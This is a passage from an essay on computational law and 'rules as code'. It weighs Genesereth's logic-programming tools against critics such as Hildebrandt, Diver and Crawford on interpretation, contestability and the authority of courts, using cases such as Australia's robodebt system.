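Surden made a related point in 2013, years before Pasquale's criticism, while moderating the panel on the speeding experiment. According to Robohub, he said that TurboTax involves many judgments and design decisions, and that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepts them "more or less unquestioned". This fits his view that predictability depends on how officials behave. If the IRS routinely accepts a particular reading, a taxpayer can usually rely on it, even if a court might have preferred another.

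But routine acceptance is weak evidence that the software is right. If a program misses a deduction, the taxpayer pays too much and may never find out, and the IRS has little reason to object. Acceptance also doesn't address Pasquale's point about remedies, which matter when the software is wrong.

### Who would notice a wrong reading?

The main reply from Genesereth's side is that people can inspect a logic program and get explanations of its conclusions. This helps users who have entered a wrong fact, such as the wrong income, because they can see the mistake in the explanation and correct it.

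A wrong reading is much harder for an ordinary user to spot. If a tool asks about child support but not student loans, its explanation may be entirely true without showing that it should have asked about both. If a tool has replaced the courts' hardship test with the poverty line, a borrower can see the figure but probably won't know that judges use a more generous standard. Escher and colleagues note that a benefits system in Colorado asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", although no legal text used the term. An applicant might have found the question insulting without realising that it had no basis in law.

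Inspection is more useful to experts. A legal aid lawyer who found the poverty line in a published encoding could report it once, on behalf of every user. Genesereth's method has this advantage only if developers publish their rules, and much legal software is proprietary. Someone with legal knowledge must also read the published rules.

The other reply is that courts will correct any remaining errors. Courts can do this, but often only after a program has repeated an error many times. Australia's "robodebt" system, which automatically raised welfare debts, contained legal errors that produced hundreds of thousands of wrong claims. It led to a class action settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion, according to Witt and colleagues. Robodebt wasn't one of Genesereth's systems, but any widely used encoding can spread an error in the same way.

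### What language models change

Since Genesereth voiced his doubts about language technology, researchers affiliated with CodeX have proposed in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* that language models write logic programs for a conventional reasoner to run. The paper's 2025 test scores are out of date because newer models have replaced the ones tested, and its simplified insurance contract was an easier test than a full statute. In April 2026, CodeX held a panel on computational law as a basis for AI reasoning.

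Slips are the errors that language models are best placed to reduce. When a program breaks the rules of its language, the computer rejects it, and a model can use the error message to try again, but a misreading of the law produces no error message. Several models might agree on the same wrong reading, just as the Australian coders could agree on a list of atoms without settling what the Act meant. Developers would still need to test the code against decided cases, preferably ones the model hadn't seen.

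Language models might help most with missing facts. Every team in the bankruptcy experiment made users choose from fixed answers, and none considered letting them describe their situation in their own words. With a language model, an ambulance driver could say they were collecting an injured jogger from the park, and the model could generate a question about emergencies before passing the facts to the logic program. But the model would then be selecting the relevant facts, which is a legal judgment, and the logic program's explanation would cover only the steps after that selection.

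## Who decides what the law means once it is in code?

Even an error-free encoding can raise the question of who had the authority to choose its reading of the law. In constitutional democracies, legislatures write rules, officials apply them, and independent courts settle disputes about what they mean. Critics fear that encoding gives the courts' job to whoever writes the program, usually a government agency or a company.

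### The gap between a rule and its execution

In *Introductory Address* (2023), written for a conference on the future of computational law, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that the rule of law requires institutions that limit the state's power, including independent courts where people can challenge decisions. She argues that those courts, not the legislature that enacted a rule, must have the last word on what the rule means.

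Hildebrandt thinks the gap between a rule and its execution protects people from arbitrary power, because it gives them room to object that the rule doesn't cover their case and to take the objection to a judge. Without the gap, the body that wrote the rule would be judging its own case. Many people instead think the rule of law means that everyone follows the rules and officials enforce them without exception, which would make the gap a defect and software that closed it an improvement. Hildebrandt thinks this ideal is backwards, and she suspects that it lies behind many claims for rules as code.

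Suppose a council bans vehicles from its park and installs a camera that fines the owner of every vehicle that enters. An ambulance service can ask a court to rule that the ban was not meant to cover ambulances. But if the law made the camera's output final, the council's programmers would have decided whether the ban covers ambulances, and the ambulance service would have no way to appeal.

Hildebrandt also makes the stronger claim that law can't be computed at all. Applying a rule takes judgment. Legal principles and human rights guide that judgment but don't dictate it. The meaning of ordinary language also keeps changing, while code keeps the interpretation it was written with. This claim is harder to defend for a rule that sets a fixed numerical limit, and Hildebrandt herself asks whether some legal norms might be algorithmic by nature. But her argument about protection doesn't depend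 on it. Even if a program always applied the rule correctly, people would still need an independent body that could check.

She uses "computational law" much more narrowly than Genesereth does, applying it only to systems whose output has legal effect, as when a legislature gives code the force of law or a computer's prediction determines the outcome of a court case. She concludes that computational law in this sense "has no future in constitutional democracies". That conclusion doesn't apply to advisory tools such as Portico.

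### Advice and its influence

Hildebrandt's other conclusion does apply to advisory tools. She argues that software without legal force can still have an "effect on legal effect", meaning it influences how people's legal positions change. Officials may accept a program's suggestion without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. Legislators who draft with code in mind may avoid rules that can't be written as code.

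This objection is too broad to settle much, since textbooks and government leaflets also influence legal decisions. The important question is whether the influence makes it easier or harder for people to contest a rule. Diver, who worked on the same research project as Hildebrandt, offers a way to tell by contrasting legalism with legality. Under legalism, rules are commands and a citizen's only role is to obey. Legality gives citizens some part in making the rules, however distant, and lets them dispute what the rules mean in their own case.

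Diver thinks some uses of rules as code strengthen legality. If drafters tag the structure of a statute, a lawyer can find which provisions were in force on a given day and build a better argument. If drafters check a bill's logic, fewer people have to go to court over a drafting error.

He is more worried about tools that give advice or check compliance, because users may not realise that the answer is only one reading of the law. He also fears a two-tier system in which people with money hire lawyers to argue for a better reading, while everyone else gets the program's standard answer.

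Diver's most concrete evidence of harm comes from Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit that the government runs largely through software. The Child Poverty Action Group, a charity, found that the system's version of the rules differed from the legislation. The design also prevented workarounds that officials might have used, such as letting someone claim early when fairness called for it. The charity thought better design could have avoided some of these problems. Because this evidence concerns an agency that applies its own encoding to real claims, it supports his concern about private advisory tools only indirectly.

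### One team for law and code

Merigoux objects to proposals that have policy officials, legislative drafters and programmers write both the law and its encoding as one team, then test their work on the people who will have to follow the rules. He argues that this goes against the separation of powers. Lawmakers, administrators and the public may have conflicting interests, and legislatures exist partly to work out compromises in the open. He thinks supporters either ignore this problem or assume that publishing the source code solves it.

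This seems overstated as a criticism of drafting. In many parliamentary systems the government already prepares most bills and consults the people affected, and parliament still has to pass the result. The criticism is stronger if officials then use the team's code to decide cases, because the people who wrote the rule have also chosen how to apply it before any court has considered it. Diver adds that they decide when the program should pass a case to a human. Neither point applies to Genesereth's compliance tools, whose developers don't write the law.

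How serious this is depends on the code's legal status. Jeffrey Barnes, an Australian legal scholar, considers three possibilities in *Comments on Cracking The Code* (2020), a set of responses by Barnes, Pompeu Casanovas and colleagues to the OECD paper.

If the code were authoritative, courts would have to accept its answers. Barnes thinks this would breach the separation of powers, which in Australia would make the law invalid. It is also unclear what a court should do about a programming error if the faulty code is itself the law. Diver agrees that encodings should never have legal effect, and adds that if a judge filled a gap in the code with an ordinary written judgment, a programmer, probably working for the government, would have to interpret that judgment to turn it into code.

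Code could instead be an official aid, like the worked examples in some statutes. A court can consult an example, but the rule prevails if they conflict. Code written after the law passed wouldn't qualify, because courts would regard it as self-serving. Even code written alongside a bill would help only if a court could reasonably attribute its answers to Parliament. Barnes doubts that a court could do so unless ordinary members had been able to follow the analysis.

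The most modest option is to treat the code as administrative support for routine decisions. Barnes thinks it would then be misleading to call the code official. Germany's planned trial will make the distinction between administrative support and official code harder to maintain, because the interpretation in a shared reference version could decide most cases in practice, even though courts remain free to reject it.

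### Code as a drafting aid

Matthew Waddington drafts legislation in Jersey and leads its Computer-Readable Legislation Project. In an interview with Soni and Adithya (2025), *On Rules as Code, Legislative Drafting, and Discretion*, he says he wants computers to follow only the logical structure of a statute, such as its conditions and its exceptions to exceptions. He says the aim isn't to automate decisions, and he is happy to use vague words like "reasonable" as long as the statute makes clear who decides what is reasonable.

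Waddington imagines a law that requires anyone with a dog at home to display a notice that people can read from the street. Somebody has to judge whether the notice is readable, and whether the dog lives there if a divorced couple take turns keeping it. The legislature could avoid these judgments by relying on a dog register and street photographs, but then a homeowner might be prosecuted because a passer-by blocked the camera's view of the notice. Waddington thinks no government would pass that version of the law. A computer can usefully record that if there is a dog at the house, there must be a notice. Even then, a court may find that the constitution or human rights law requires a different reading.

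Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office (2026), in *Computer-Readable Legislation Project*, describes how this works in practice:

1. A drafter rewrites a provision as an if-then statement, using the words of the draft.
2. A small program converts the statement into L4, a programming language for law.
3. A web page turns the L4 version into a map of the conditions and the legal effect.
4. The drafter or a policy officer clicks on each condition to say whether it is met, and the map shows whether the legal effect follows.

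The user can then try different facts to see whether the draft produces the results the government wants. The tool is still a demonstration. It runs on a public website, so drafters can't use it for confidential bills, and the project has continued without dedicated funding since mid-2025.

In *Issues with the use and coding of "may" in Commonwealth legislation* (2025), Waddington also rejects the common assumption that rules as code suits only laws that leave no discretion. For example, if a minister "may" grant a licence to anyone over 18, an encoding can record who holds this power and who is eligible without predicting the minister's decision.

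In Jersey's case, this largely answers Merigoux and Barnes, because the tool doesn't decide cases and only the enacted text is law. It is a much weaker defence of Genesereth. Waddington says that very little law, and perhaps none, can be fully automated. Genesereth's orchid app uses a camera to identify the plant, which is the kind of machine judgment Waddington finds absurd in the dog law. But a mistaken warning not to pick a flower does far less harm than a mistaken prosecution, so the app is easier to defend as advice than it would be as enforcement.

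Other supporters reply that an encoding is only one interpretation, which anyone can contest. Morris takes this view, as do Tom Barraclough and colleagues. Diver accepts the description but doubts that it solves the problem. A client can ask a lawyer whether the rule can be read another way, but someone filling in an online form sees only the questions its designers chose. A tool that clearly stated the limits of its answer would reduce this concern, though it might be harder to sell.

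### Laws that few people read

Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public law at the University of Sydney, doubts that people engage with legislation in the way Hildebrandt and Diver assume. In *Rules as code, the rule of law, and the problem of complex legislation* (2025), she argues that there is already so much legislation that hardly anyone reads it critically. Officials rely on internal guides, and the public relies on automated systems. In her view, much legislation already consists of complicated if-then conditions, so writing it for computers would lose less than critics think. She also points out that the right to contest a decision doesn't help someone who never learned that a benefit existed.

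Crawford may well be right about most readers, but people can benefit from the courts without reading legislation or suing anyone. According to Louis de Koker, another contributor to the collection by Barnes and colleagues, Australia's government conceded in 2019, after a legal challenge, that its robodebt method was invalid. The challenge provided the protection that Hildebrandt wants to keep, but only years after the first demands for payment.

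Crawford's point about official advice is harder for the critics. She and Janina Boughey found tens of automated systems that the Australian and British governments use to give people individual information about matters like tax and social security. She expects that the public will treat this information as the law, though in many countries it has little or no legal weight.

De Koker illustrates the danger with a case that didn't involve rules as code. In December 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent a Mr Pintarich a letter accepting A$839,115.43 as a lump sum that included interest. He paid on time, and the office then demanded about A$335,000 more in interest. An official had typed details into a template and sent the letter without reading it. The Federal Court sympathised with Pintarich but ruled for the tax office by a majority. It held that a decision requires a person to reach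 a conclusion, and nobody had reached one about the interest. Hildebrandt and Diver want to deny legal effect to machine output to protect people from the state, but in this case the letter's lack of legal effect helped the tax office at the expense of a taxpayer who had relied on it.

Crawford finds no easy remedy. A disclaimer telling users not to rely on the advice makes the advice much less useful. Governments could agree to be bound by what their systems tell people, as they sometimes are by tax rulings, but this would weaken the principle that courts decide what legislation means. She thinks the best answer may be more accurate advice, which would be easier to achieve if legislation left programmers fewer choices of interpretation. This would be the influence on drafting that Hildebrandt warns against. Crawford cautiously accepts it, but ends by asking whether governments should be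 passing so much complex law.

Ződi and Bódig (2025) respond to other scholars' prediction that code will displace much of the law. In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, they call the idea of code's total domination "premature at best". They discuss technology that makes a rule impossible to break, such as a golf cart whose satellite navigation keeps it on a fixed path. They argue that theorists such as Roger Brownsword and William Lucy compare this technology with criminal law or contract, where court disputes help to shape the rules. Ződi and Bódig think it has more in common with the detailed safety standards that modern states have long issued, which settle most questions in advance. The people who design and own the technology also remain subject to the law. Ződi and Bódig concede that courts lose influence where code prevents violations,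 because fewer disputes reach them.

This helps Genesereth's case a little, since building codes are the kind of detailed regulation they have in mind. But someone who ignores Portico's advice can still build an unlawful extension, so the debate about displacement applies to Genesereth's advisory tools only if they are used to enforce the law.

### The cop in the backseat

In *The Cop in the Backseat* (2021), a post for CodeX, Genesereth imagines a friendly police officer or dashboard computer that tells drivers the speed limit and where they can park or make a U-turn. He suggests that "driving instructor" might be a better name. The alternative is a computer that immediately reports each violation to the motor vehicle department. The dashboard could show the driver's unpaid fines and insurance premium alongside the speed, and Genesereth wonders whether people would drive more cautiously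 as they watched their bills grow.

Under Hildebrandt's definition, the friendly version isn't computational law, because its advice changes nobody's legal position. Whether the reporting version qualifies depends on how fines are issued. A person still makes the decision if an officer reviews each report before issuing a fine, but if the department adds the fine automatically, the driver owes money because of a program's output. That is a legal effect, even if a court can later cancel the fine. The program's designers would also have to decide what counts as one offence, the question on which programmers given the same speed limit disagreed widely.

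In his 2021 talk, Genesereth says that people often tell him the reporting version will never happen, and he replies that the question is whether it should. He thinks it could make roads safer but raises concerns about privacy, and he leaves the question open. He also lists less "random enforcement" among the benefits of computational law, because people resent paying a penalty when others get away with the same thing. This is a fair complaint, since officers who can let drivers off can do so unequally. But in Genesereth's own example of a man driving his pregnant wife to hospital, a police officer could hear his explanation and let him go, while the reporting computer would fine him and he would have to persuade a court afterwards.

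Genesereth also claims that the technology can democratize the law by bringing it out of the courtroom and the law office to ordinary people as they decide what to do. Crawford's argument supports him here, because people can't plan around rules or claim benefits they don't know about. An explanation that identifies the rule behind a refusal could also help someone challenge the decision. But Genesereth is talking about access to the law, whereas Diver's legality also requires that people have a say in what the law means. The friendly cop offers only access, and the reporting cop makes drivers easier to police without giving them any more say.

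### Courts as debuggers

Genesereth leaves a role for the courts, describing legislation as social programming and adjudication as "legal debugging". Judges deal with the ambiguities and exceptions that legislators missed, and their precedents repair the law for later cases. This is compatible with Hildebrandt's view that courts should have the last word, but the comparison makes interpretation sound like correcting someone else's mistakes. Barnes regards interpretation as part of making law, and quotes an English judge who called judges "finishers, refiners and polishers of legislation". Courts also do more than help legislators achieve what they intended, since in many countries they can strike down a law that works exactly as planned.

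In his 2015 white paper, Genesereth suggests that regulators may write "more and more categorical regulations" as the technology becomes established. This would extend the technology's reach and reduce the role he gives to courts. Denmark's government already asks for simple rules and unambiguous terms where possible, to reduce the need for officials' discretion and allow more automated processing. Legislators can have good reasons for such rules. Waddington points out that paying every family of a given size the same benefit is quicker than assessing each one, and avoids inconsistent assessments. But if legislators choose fixed rules because software can apply them, the technology is influencing policy, and judges and officials have less room to respond to unusual cases.

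Genesereth replies that computers allow detailed rules without the harm that complexity usually does, so categorical rules needn't treat everyone alike. He suggests speed limits that vary with the type of car, or even with the driver's age, eyesight or blood pressure. No road sign could show such a limit, so drivers would have to rely on the dashboard and would find it hard to tell whether the figure was right. He began by complaining that people can't find out what the law requires, but these limits would leave them dependent on whoever wrote the program.

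He also predicts that adjudication may become automated, at least partly, in the "not too distant future". He imagines systems that both apply rules and modify them to handle particular cases. Eventually, software might help regulators cover so many cases in advance that nobody would need a court afterwards. He admits that this would require some account of what people want and how to treat them equitably, and said in 2021 that adequate technology didn't exist. Language models have since reduced the technical obstacle, but they don't give a program a court's authority or independence.

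This forecast undermines his defence of imperfect encodings, which is that courts can deal with the failures. If a program takes over that work, people will need some other independent body to correct its mistakes. A human judge who approved each result could fill that role, but only by examining the case afresh. Merigoux describes a tool, officially supported by the Italian government, that predicts how courts will rule on rent relief for businesses affected by Covid. Its developers present it as a way to explain court decisions, but suggest that it could also assist judges. Merigoux notes that nothing would stop a judge from adopting its output as the decision.
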